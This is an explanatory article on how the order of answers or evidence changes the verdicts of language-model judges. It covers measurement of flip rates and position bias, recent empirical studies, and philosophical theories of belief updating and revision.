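# Order dependence in language model judgments and what it means for evaluation

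## What order dependence is and how it is measured

Order dependence is a change in a judge's verdict caused only by the order in which it sees the same material. Suppose a language model reads a newspaper article and two summaries of it, X and then Y, and prefers X. When the summaries are swapped and nothing else changes, the model prefers Y, so it has picked the first summary both times. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 200 science articles from the Guardian in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. One of their four judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of the pairs. Swapping the summaries doesn't change which is better, so at least one verdict in each of those pairs was wrong, unless the summaries were equally good and the judge had to pick one anyway, as the instructions in this test required.

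A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including the instructions, the question and any attached material. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely piece. In a conversation, each message from the user or the model is called a turn, and the software includes all earlier turns in the next prompt.

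An AI judge is a language model that grades, compares or approves the work of people or other models. Its verdict may be a choice, a score, a probability or a decision to allow or block something. A common task is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. A prompt is a single sequence, so one answer has to come first.

### Three kinds of order

In the simplest kind of order dependence, a model's judgment changes with the order of the options. A clean test swaps only the two answers and keeps the question, the wording of both answers, the instructions, the model version and its settings fixed. The rest of the layout must also stay the same. When Zarei and colleagues moved the article from before the summaries to after them, three of their four judges switched from favoring the summary shown first to favoring the one shown second.

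Another kind of order dependence concerns the order of evidence, when a judge reads several items bearing on a claim and then reports how likely the claim is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this by placing one piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and filling the other nine places with the same neutral padding in the same sequence. A model unaffected by order would report the same probability all four times. The paper measures departures from this in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false). One model's stated belief rose as much when the evidence came last as when it came first, so comparing only those two positions would have missed the effect of order.

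The order of conversational turns is the hardest to test cleanly, because the model writes some of the turns. If an experimenter swaps two of the user's messages, the model's replies between them will probably change too, so the final verdict follows a conversation that differs in content as well as order. The experimenter can insert the same scripted replies in both versions, or let the model reply freely and count any changes in its replies as part of the order effect. Some messages cannot be moved, such as "revise your previous answer", which makes no sense as an opening. Pushback, a message that disputes a verdict without adding evidence, can be used to test order only if the comparison conversation contains the same message in a different position. Otherwise the experiment tests the effect of adding the message.

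### Flip rate and slot preference

The flip rate is the share of cases in which reordering the same material changes the verdict. The repeat-run rate is the share in which rerunning the identical prompt changes the verdict. Position bias is a systematic preference for an option because of where it appears. Primacy means that what came first has more influence, and recency means that what came last does. In a pairwise comparison, picking the first slot in both orders counts toward primacy, and picking the second slot in both counts toward recency.

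Here is an invented example. A judge compares 200 pairs of answers in both orders and has to name a winner each time.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins | 140 | 70% |
| First slot wins twice | 45 | 22.5% |
| Second slot wins twice | 15 | 7.5% |

The flip rate is (45 + 15) / 200, or 30%. The slot preference is 22.5% minus 7.5%, or 15 percentage points in favor of the first slot. Some papers express the same preference as the first slot's share of all verdicts. The first slot wins one verdict in each of the 140 stable pairs and two in each of the 45 primacy pairs, which gives it 230 of the 400 verdicts, or 57.5%. That is 7.5 points above an even split, half the 15-point slot preference, so readers need to check which of the two figures a paper reports.

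In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges kept their verdict on 64.8% of comparisons when the order was swapped. They chose whichever option came first in both orders on 15.0%, and whichever came second on 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably changed between a tie and a preference for one option.

If the invented judge has a repeat-run rate of 10%, about 20 of the 200 pairs would flip even without any order effect, because a swap also involves a second run. These random flips should split about evenly between the two slots, 10 and 10. Subtracting them leaves 35 pairs on the first-slot side and 5 on the second-slot side. On this reading, order accounts for 40 of the 60 flips.

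The subtraction has a simple justification. Let p₁ be the chance that the judge picks answer X when X comes first, and p₂ the chance that it picks X when X comes second. If the runs are independent and ties are not allowed, then:

- two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁);
- two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂), depending on the order;
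- the opposite-order figure minus the average of the two same-order figures is (p₁ − p₂)².

So the gap between the flip rate and the repeat-run rate is the average of (p₁ − p₂)², the squared shift in the judge's choice probabilities when the order changes. The slot preference is the average of p₁ − p₂, without the square. If putting an answer first raises its chance of being chosen by 10 points on every pair, the slot preference is 10 points, but the flip rate exceeds the repeat-run rate by only one point, so a small, steady bias is easy to miss when looking only at flips.

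### Why a verdict flips

Two judges with the same 30% flip rate can differ in how much order affects them. Imagine that the invented counts were 30 first-slot pairs and 30 second-slot pairs. If the repeat-run rate rose to 30%, the judge's erratic verdicts would account for all the flips, with no effect of order. If the repeat-run rate stayed at 10%, order would matter a good deal, but the judge would lean toward the first slot on some pairs and toward the second on others.

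*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an automated judge on pairs of statements from political science studies. When the same request was repeated, the judge picked a different winner 1.4% of the time. Swapping the order of the statements changed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. The judge favored the statement shown second in the first study, but had almost no overall preference for either position in the other.

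Even without a repeat-run rate, a flip rate above 50% shows that independent random variation can't be the only cause of the flips. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares two extreme judges. The first has a stable preference between the answers and picks its preferred answer with probability p in each run. It flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. The second ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, so it flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. In the paper's experiment, a judge from Google's Gemma 2 family flipped on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot about 88% of the time. Most published flip rates are below 50%, where the rate alone leaves the cause ambiguous.

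Slot preference and random variation both affect more verdicts when the two answers are close in quality. If a judge adds a small bonus to whichever answer comes first, an answer that leads by more than the bonus wins in both orders, but when the lead is smaller, whichever answer comes first wins. Random variation likewise can overturn a verdict only when the gap is small. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges on answers from six models of very different ability and on six answers from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high on the single model's answers, which were more closely matched. Their measure counts any pair whose verdict changes when the order is swapped, so it doesn't separate how much of the rise came from slot preference and how much from chance.

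The evidence on near ties is mixed, though. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs of summaries were barely more alike in content when the judges' verdict changed with the order than when it stayed the same, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. The difference may be small because nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases of equal length, so their similarity varied little. Two texts can also be very similar and still differ in quality, for instance when one gets a key fact wrong.

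Allowing the judge to declare a tie complicates the counting, because it can then name a winner in one order and call the answers equal in the other. Researchers must decide whether to count that as a flip. Zarei and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with the article placed before the summaries. When they offered an "equal" option, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but the judge said "equal" in exactly one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. Ties also change the level of agreement expected by chance. *mimeo* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 kept its verdict about answer quality on 54% of swapped pairs in one experiment and 75% in another, and warns against comparing such figures with 50% when ties are possible.

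### How much verdicts vary when nothing moves

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave the same judges the same comparisons fifty times. The test set had 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, math and ethics. Each task came with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The answers were chosen to be close in quality, and averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025), run at temperature 1.

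On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most frequent verdict for their question, but the rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all fifty runs on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight questions with rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible because "tie" was a third outcome and the most frequent verdict occurred in only 44% of runs. A single run matched the most frequent verdict from the fifty runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% required a vote over 11 runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

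The 13.6% that Yagubyan calls a flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. Yagubyan reads it as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but the chance that two runs disagree with each other is higher, at least 18% for both judges when calculated from the paper's question-by-question figures. A more serious problem is that the protocol randomized which answer came first from trial to trial. Some of the variation may therefore be order dependence, so the study doesn't isolate how much verdicts vary when the order stays fixed.

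*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives a cleaner figure because it kept the order fixed, set the temperature to zero and ran every comparison ten times. The share of run pairs that disagreed depended heavily on the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly 10% on one of the benchmarks. Gemini's disagreements were again concentrated in certain items. On items where its verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. It is not settled why a judge's verdicts vary at temperature zero. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences that depend on how the provider's servers group requests, but did not test this. The measured rates may also be too low, because the servers could sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of computing a new one.

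Ideally, both rates would be measured for the same judge. Zarei and colleagues did this on a subset of 50 articles, placing the summaries before the article and giving the judge no "equal" option.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on an identical rerun | Pairs that flipped on a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

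Chance explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips but could explain more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. Anyone relying only on the swap results would therefore overestimate how much order affects GPT-OSS-120b's judgments.

A judge that gives consistent verdicts when rerun can still favor one slot. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges for slot preference and reran 16 of them on identical material. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 16, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest slot preference of the 21, with the first slot's share of wins 19 percentage points away from an even split.

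## When the order of evidence ought to matter

A judge whose verdict changes with the order of its evidence looks irrational. Spelled out, the argument for that charge has three premises:

1. Both orders give the judge the same evidence.
2. A rational judge's final belief depends only on its starting beliefs and the evidence.
3. Its verdict depends only on its final belief.

If all of this holds, a judge that starts from the same beliefs both times should reach the same verdict. Language models easily meet the starting condition, since two fresh conversations with the same model version and instructions begin in the same state.

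The step from belief to verdict is the least problematic, though it fails for exact ties, where a judge that has to name a winner can pick either answer. The main theories of rational belief disagree about whether belief should depend only on the evidence. Whether two orders contain the same evidence varies from case to case.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a probability should change when evidence comes in. It is easiest to follow with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and two items of evidence E₁ and E₂:

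odds(H | E₁, E₂) = odds(H) × P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | ¬H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, ¬H)

The vertical bar means "given" and ¬ means "not". Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the item is if H is true than if H is false. Multiplying the two numerators gives P(E₁, E₂ | H), the probability of getting both items if H is true, and multiplying the denominators gives P(E₁, E₂ | ¬H). Neither product depends on which item came first, so the same evidence gives the same final probability in either order, a property called commutativity. People often depart from Bayes' rule, but by that standard the order of the evidence should not affect the final belief.

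The ratio for the second item has to account for the first, which matters whenever the two are connected. Suppose a driver and a local radio station both report that a bridge is closed, and the station gets some of its news from drivers. If the bridge is closed, the driver reports it with probability 0.8, the station with probability 0.7, and both do with probability 0.6. If the bridge is open, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.1.

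| Order of reports | First report multiplies the odds by | Second report multiplies them by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, then station | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Station, then driver | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Starting from even odds, the probability that the bridge is closed ends at 6/7, or about 0.86, in both orders. But the driver's report multiplies the odds by 4 when it comes first and by 3 when it comes second. A judge that gives a probability after each item can therefore rationally respond less to the same report when it arrives later, as long as its final probability is the same in both orders.

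A stable answer also doesn't show that the judge has reasoned well. Someone who forgot that the station listens to drivers would multiply 4 by 2 and get odds of 8, or a probability of 0.89, which is equally overconfident in both orders.

### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Bayes' rule assumes that the judge becomes certain of each item of evidence. Often that isn't so. Someone who glimpses a parked car through fog may come away 80% confident that it is blue, without being able to state any fact about the glimpse that would justify the number. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The experience sets new probabilities e₁, …, eₙ for a list of possibilities E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true. Every other probability then follows from the formula

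q(A) = e₁ p(A | E₁) + … + eₙ p(A | Eₙ)

where p is the old probability and q the new one. If a blue car would be Ana's with probability 0.6 and a car of another color would be hers with probability 0.1, the glimpse makes the probability that the car is Ana's 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. The rule assumes that the glimpse changes how likely the car is to be blue and leaves those two conditional probabilities alone.

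Jeffrey's rule does not commute. If the probability that a car is blue starts at 0.5, one input sets it to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.3, the final value is 0.3. In the reverse order, it is 0.8. The later input "overwrites" the earlier one, in the words of *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022). When the inputs concern different questions, such as the car's color and its make, the order only sometimes matters. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that the two orders give the same result if and only if an initial input about color would leave the probabilities for make unchanged and an initial input about make would leave those for color unchanged.

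Some philosophers took this as a defect in the rule. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces their worry to two assumptions. One is that the same learning should lead to the same beliefs in either order, which Wagner accepts. The other is that the same learning always produces the same new probabilities, which Wagner calls "profoundly mistaken". Rudolf Carnap had already explained the problem in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, pointing out that a person's new probability reflects everything they know, including what they knew before the latest experience.

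Carnap's point is easier to see in odds. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies the odds by 3/7, while moving from 0.8 to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/28, which takes much stronger evidence. In the reversed sequence, the step from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 28/3. So the two sequences use the same two probabilities but involve different evidence. Giving each input a fixed factor keeps the evidence the same. An input that would move a person from 0.5 to 0.8 has a factor of 4, and one that would move them from 0.5 to 0.3 has a factor of 3/7. Together they multiply the odds by 12/7 in either order.

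| What the inputs fix | "0.8" input first | "0.3" input first |
|---|---|---|
| The new probability | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The factor applied to the odds | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Hartry Field showed in 1978 that Jeffrey's formula can be rewritten in terms of Bayes factors (ratios of new odds to old odds), and that updates with the same factors give the same result in either order. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* concludes that identical learning means identical Bayes factors, and that the concern about order was unjustified.

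The update has to use odds. Jeffrey tried a simpler version that used ratios of new to old probabilities, and Wagner shows how it fails. In the example above, the "0.8" input multiplies the probability of "blue" by 1.6 and the probability of "not blue" by 0.4. If someone currently assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, those ratios give 0.48 and 0.28, which don't add up to 1. Jeffrey's own published example had the same fault, with intermediate probabilities that summed to 441/437. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 fixes this and gives 0.63 again, because rescaling preserves the odds.

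Daniel Garber objected to Field's version in 1980. If a foggy glimpse multiplies the odds by 4, a second identical glimpse takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.94, and a third takes it to 0.98. But staring at a blurry car shouldn't make anyone nearly certain of its color. Under Jeffrey's original rule, the probability stays at 0.8 however often the person looks, and *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) states the general result that extra copies of the same evidence make no difference to a Jeffrey update. Garber's objection works only if each glimpse counts as fresh evidence. A second look through the same fog depends heavily on the first, just as the radio station depended on the driver, so its factor given the first look should be close to 1. Garber's example is a good reason not to attach a fixed factor to a type of experience, but it gives little reason to abandon commutativity.

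The remaining question is when two experiences count as the same, which is how Lange (2000) approached the dispute in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative*. Gyenis, in *Bayes rules all*, interprets Jeffrey's rule as a way to handle evidence that is certain but unspecified. The person learned something definite, how the car looked in the fog, but the rule records only the resulting probability. On this reading, the order dependence comes from leaving evidence out of the description. Virtual evidence methods, which describe an uncertain input by its likelihoods, do commute, as *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* notes.

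When a judge is given probabilities as evidence, whether their order should matter depends on whether one forecaster had seen the other's work. Suppose one forecaster puts an event at 80% and another puts it at 30%. If both started from 50% and worked from independent information, the order in which the judge reads them should make no difference. If the second forecaster had read the first one's analysis, understood it fully and still settled on 30%, then that number already takes the 80% forecast into account, and the judge should lean heavily toward 30%. The judge can't tell which case applies from a prompt that gives only the two numbers.

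### The AGM postulates

Many judgments don't involve probabilities. A judge may accept that a contract is valid or that a program has a bug, and give up that belief when something contradicts it. Belief revision is the formal theory of such changes. Its best-known rules, the AGM postulates, are named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in a 1985 paper. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) still describes AGM as the dominant approach.

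The theory represents a judge's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. This is an idealization, since no real judge believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Adding a sentence p and its consequences without removing anything gives K + p. Revising by p gives K * p, which may require giving up old beliefs to avoid a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists six basic postulates and two supplementary ones, which are the last two in this table. Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, ∈ for "is in", ∉ for "is not in", and ⊆ for "is contained in".

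| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The new beliefs include all their consequences. | K * p = Cn(K * p) |
| Success | The judge believes the new sentence. | p ∈ K * p |
| Inclusion | Revision adds nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and p. | K * p ⊆ K + p |
| Vacuity | If p fits the old beliefs, the judge just adds it. | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p |
| Consistency | A consistent input leads to consistent beliefs. | If p is consistent, so is K * p |
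| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. | If p and q are equivalent, K * p = K * q |
| Superexpansion | Revising by "p and q" adds nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q |
| Subexpansion | If q fits the beliefs after p, revising by "p and q" gives at least as much. | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) |

When two inputs contradict each other, the final beliefs of any judge that follows the Success and Consistency postulates depend on which input comes last. Let p be "the bridge was closed at noon on Monday" and q be "the bridge was open at noon on Monday". A judge that takes in p and then q must believe q, by Success, and can't also believe p, by Consistency. In the reverse order, it must believe p and can't believe q.

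When the inputs fit together, the postulates make their order irrelevant. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern derive that if q is consistent with the beliefs that result from revising by p, then revising by p and then by q is the same as revising once by "p and q". If p is also consistent with the beliefs that result from revising by q, the reverse order gives the same result. So order can matter only if at least one input conflicts with what the judge believes after taking in the other.

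How much this matters depends on whether a judge should accept whatever it heard last, as Success requires. Friedman and Halpern describe a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. The scientist probably won't abandon the theory after one trial. Observing something is different from accepting it, and Success is plausible only for inputs that the judge has already decided to accept.

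Friedman and Halpern then distinguish two ways of thinking about inputs. If the judge knows its inputs to be true, Success holds, but the judge can never learn p and later learn ¬p, because both can't be true. If inputs are merely claims, the judge has to weigh them against what it already believes, and it doesn't automatically accept the newest one. The flip between "closed" and "open" requires mixing the two, so that the judge accepts each claim without question even though the claims are unreliable enough to contradict each other.

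Describing conflicting evidence as reports often removes the conflict. "The driver said the bridge was closed" and "the station said it was open" can both be true, and under Bayes' rule a judge can update on them in either order and reach the same conclusion. A test that presents contradictory statements as bare facts is a poor test of rationality, because it leaves unclear whether the judge should treat them as facts or as reports.

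### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

The AGM postulates constrain each revision but put few limits on how one revision should affect the next. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further rules. They replaced the set of beliefs with a state E, which also includes a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, and the judge believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, state the rules as follows, where B(E) is the set of beliefs in state E, p is the earlier input and q is the later one.

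| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, learning p first makes no difference to the final beliefs. | If q ⊨ p, then B(E * p * q) = B(E * q) |
| C2 | If q contradicts p, learning p first makes no difference either. | If q ⊨ ¬p, then B(E * p * q) = B(E * q) |
| C3 | If learning q alone would lead to believing p, then learning p first doesn't prevent that. | If p ∈ B(E * q), then p ∈ B(E * p * q) |
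| C4 | If learning q alone wouldn't lead to rejecting p, then learning p first doesn't cause that. | If ¬p ∉ B(E * q), then ¬p ∉ B(E * p * q) |

C2 requires more than Success. When a later input contradicts an earlier one, the judge must end up with exactly the beliefs it would have had without the earlier input.

The rules determine much less when the inputs are compatible. Suppose an engineer believes that neither of two valves is leaking. One leak would be somewhat surprising, and two more so. A report then arrives that valve 1 is leaking (p), followed by a report that valve 2 is leaking (q). Both can be true. The engineer ranks the four possible worlds by plausibility, with 0 for the most plausible and higher numbers for less plausible ones.

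Two well-known methods of revision handle this differently. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Booth and Chandler, 2018) defines both exactly. Natural revision moves the most plausible worlds in which the input is true to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Lexicographic revision moves every world in which the input is true above every world in which it is false, and keeps the previous order within each group.

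| State | Neither leaks | Only valve 1 | Only valve 2 | Both leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Natural, after p | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Natural, after p then q | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lexicographic, after p | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Lexicographic, after p then q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With natural revision, the engineer ends up believing that only valve 2 is leaking, or only valve 1 if the reports arrive in the other order. Either way, natural revision discards the earlier report, even though the later one doesn't contradict it. With lexicographic revision, the engineer believes in both leaks, whichever report came first. Both methods satisfy all the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

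The agreement under lexicographic revision is only partial, however. After p then q, the world in which only valve 2 leaks ranks above the one in which only valve 1 does, and after q then p the ranking is reversed. If the engineer then learns that at most one valve can be leaking, only the belief from the more recent report survives. Two judges can give the same verdict but respond differently to the next piece of evidence, so a test that compares only their verdicts would miss the effect of order.

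Darwiche and Pearl themselves criticized natural revision, using a case that Booth and Meyer retell. A strange animal looks like a bird. As it comes closer, it turns out to be red. An expert then establishes that it isn't a bird, and natural revision discards the belief that it is red, for no good reason. Booth and Meyer therefore add a rule: if learning q alone wouldn't lead the judge to reject p, then a judge that learns p and then q should believe p. This rule excludes natural revision but not order dependence. In the valve example, learning about valve 2 alone would leave the engineer believing that valve 1 is fine, so the rule doesn't apply. Booth and Meyer's own method, restrained revision, satisfies the rule and still discards the earlier valve report, as natural revision does.

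Always keeping the more recent input can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In another of Booth and Meyer's examples, visitors to a wildlife park see that a distant creature is red. A local person tells them that if it is red, it must be a bird. The creature then comes closer and clearly isn't a bird. The sensible response is to drop the local person's rule and go on believing that the creature is red. Lexicographic revision keeps the rule and gives up the belief that the creature is red, because the rule arrived after the sighting.

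Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, argues that no method is right in every case, and changes the red bird example to show why. A friend tells a hunter about a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter finds no bird and realizes that the two were playing a joke. This time he should also stop believing that something red was there. The inputs (bird, red, no bird) and their order are the same as before, but the right conclusion is different because of where the information came from.

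The postulates therefore permit order dependence, and they require it when inputs contradict each other. A language model that follows them can still lose valid evidence, as natural revision does, and one that violates Success may be giving an old, reliable source more weight than a new, doubtful one. A later section covers tests of models against the postulates, and both possibilities limit what can be concluded from the results.

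Several researchers have proposed dropping the preference for recent inputs. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang, in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that there is no reason to give newer items priority if the world isn't changing. They would instead combine all the observations according to their reliability. Schwind and Konieczny, in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, make order independence a postulate for cases where recency has nothing to do with reliability. Chandler and Booth, in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, take existing work on accepting several inputs at once and extend it to repeated revisions. These proposals seem a better model than the original postulates for a judge that receives several documents in a single prompt, because the order of the documents is often arbitrary.

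### When order is evidence

Reordering reports changes the evidence when the world has changed between them, although the discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't. If one message says that a server is running and a later one says that it is down, the later message describes the server's current state. In the reverse order, the same messages describe a server that has recovered. Belief revision theorists reserve "update" for learning that the world has changed and "revision" for learning more about a world that has stayed the same.

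The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that there is a book on the table should conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who learns that a person has since put a book there should not. The rules for the first case can't simply be applied to the second, because Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, prove that the counterparts of C1 and C2 are each inconsistent with the standard postulates for update.

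Timestamps remove most of this order dependence. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon suggested in 1992 that each belief should include the time it refers to. "The server was running at 9:00" and "the server was down at 10:00" support the same conclusion about 10:00 in either order. A judge given a log without timestamps may have to use the order to work out what happened when, but if the log has timestamps, its order should not affect the judgment.

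The effect of a correction can also depend on its position. If a colleague writes "sales were 14 million" and then "sorry, 40 million", the second figure replaces the first. In the opposite order, 14 million replaces 40 million. The later message has priority, even though nothing in the world has changed, because its author has withdrawn the earlier one. If two independent accountants reported 14 and 40 million, the judge would have no such reason to prefer the later figure. A correction that names its target can be moved safely, since "The March report should say 40 million, not 14" means the same thing before the March report as after it.

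The order can also reveal something about the person who chose it. Imagine a reference letter that mentions a student's original proof and her punctuality. Suppose that referees who have both facts to report start with the proof 90% of the time if the student is outstanding, and 45% of the time if she isn't. Then a letter that starts with the proof doubles the odds that she is outstanding, and one that starts with her punctuality divides them by 5.5. If the two facts alone leave the reader at even odds, the probability that she is outstanding becomes 0.67 when the proof comes first and 0.15 when her punctuality does.

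Bayes' rule covers this without any special treatment. The order is simply one more piece of evidence, with its own likelihood ratio:

odds(H | contents, order) = odds(H | contents) × P(order | contents, H) / P(order | contents, ¬H)

Order should affect the final belief exactly when the last ratio differs from 1. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) studies a more general form of the problem. A judge can update on a message's content alone if it was equally likely to receive that message in every situation where the content is true. Otherwise, it also has to consider how the message came about.

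People often put the best item first, so an AI judge that favors the first answer may be making a reasonable inference. The formula helps to assess this defense of position bias by showing how often the judge would have to expect the better answer to come first. For example, a judge might give X a 0.7 probability of being better than Y when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second. That is rational if the contents favor neither answer and the better answer comes first 70% of the time. More generally, dividing the judge's odds for X in the first slot by its odds for X in the second and taking the square root gives the odds that the better answer comes first, assuming that these don't depend on what the answers contain. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for instance, give odds of 9 and 1.5, a ratio of 6 and a square root of about 2.45, so the judge would have to expect the better answer first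 about 71% of the time.

If a coin toss decided the order, the correct figure is 50%. At least a small lean might be defensible if the judge hasn't been told about the coin toss, but no lean is defensible once the instructions state that the order is random.

### A test for when a verdict should stay the same

These conditions suggest a practical check, which anyone can apply before calling a change of verdict an error.

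1. Add to each item whatever its position was supplying, such as its date, its source or the earlier message it corrects. If an item still can't stand alone, moving it changes the evidence.
2. Ask whether this order would be just as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, given the contents. Random shuffling guarantees that. An order that a person chose usually doesn't, unless the choice had nothing to do with the claim.
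3. Give the judge this information too, because it can only be expected to ignore an order that it has reason to think is arbitrary.
4. Compare the final verdicts after all the evidence is in, and allow for the variation between identical runs.

If the material passes the first two checks and the judge has the information it needs, the final belief should be the same in every order, and so should the verdict, except in a tie.

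| Material | Should the final belief stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Two answers in random order, with a note that the order is random | Yes |
| Independent reports about a fixed event, each with its source | Yes |
| A log with a date on every entry | Yes |
| The same log without dates | No, if the entries describe a changing situation |
| "Sorry, 40 million" after an earlier figure | No |
| Points that a referee ranked by importance | No, unless the ranking has nothing to do with the claim |

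Where order should matter, the reason it matters also limits how it may affect the judgment. For example, the order of entries in an undated server log gives a judge reason to rely on the last entry, rather than the first, for the server's current state. It doesn't give the judge reason to doubt an earlier entry showing that the server was running at that time.

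## The order of the options

When language models compare two answers, many favor the one in a particular position, even if a coin toss decided the order. A judge that knows the order is random has no reason to favor either position.

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that language models judging pairs of answers sometimes preferred an answer because of its position. Their MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, made this kind of judging popular. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found the same bias in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. The favored answer was usually the first. Around the same time, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka showed that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change the answer a model gives. Each option usually has a letter as well as a position, so a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first option produce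 the same answers unless the experimenter moves the letters and the options separately.

### How large the effect is

By one measure, the problem has shrunk a great deal since then. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had seven language models compare 439 pairs of responses from public datasets that mark one response in each pair as better. They swapped the order of the responses and subtracted the repeat-run rate from the flip rate. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older models, and 6 points or less for each of the five models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

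Other recent measurements of the flip rate are much higher. The Guardian study by Zarei and colleagues used judges from 2024 and 2025. Four language models had summarized each of 200 articles, which gave six pairs per article and 1,200 per judge. One of the judges was also one of the four summarizers. Because the longer summary had won 74% of comparisons, the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, which lowered that figure to 57%. When the judges had to name a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, depending on the layout of the prompt.

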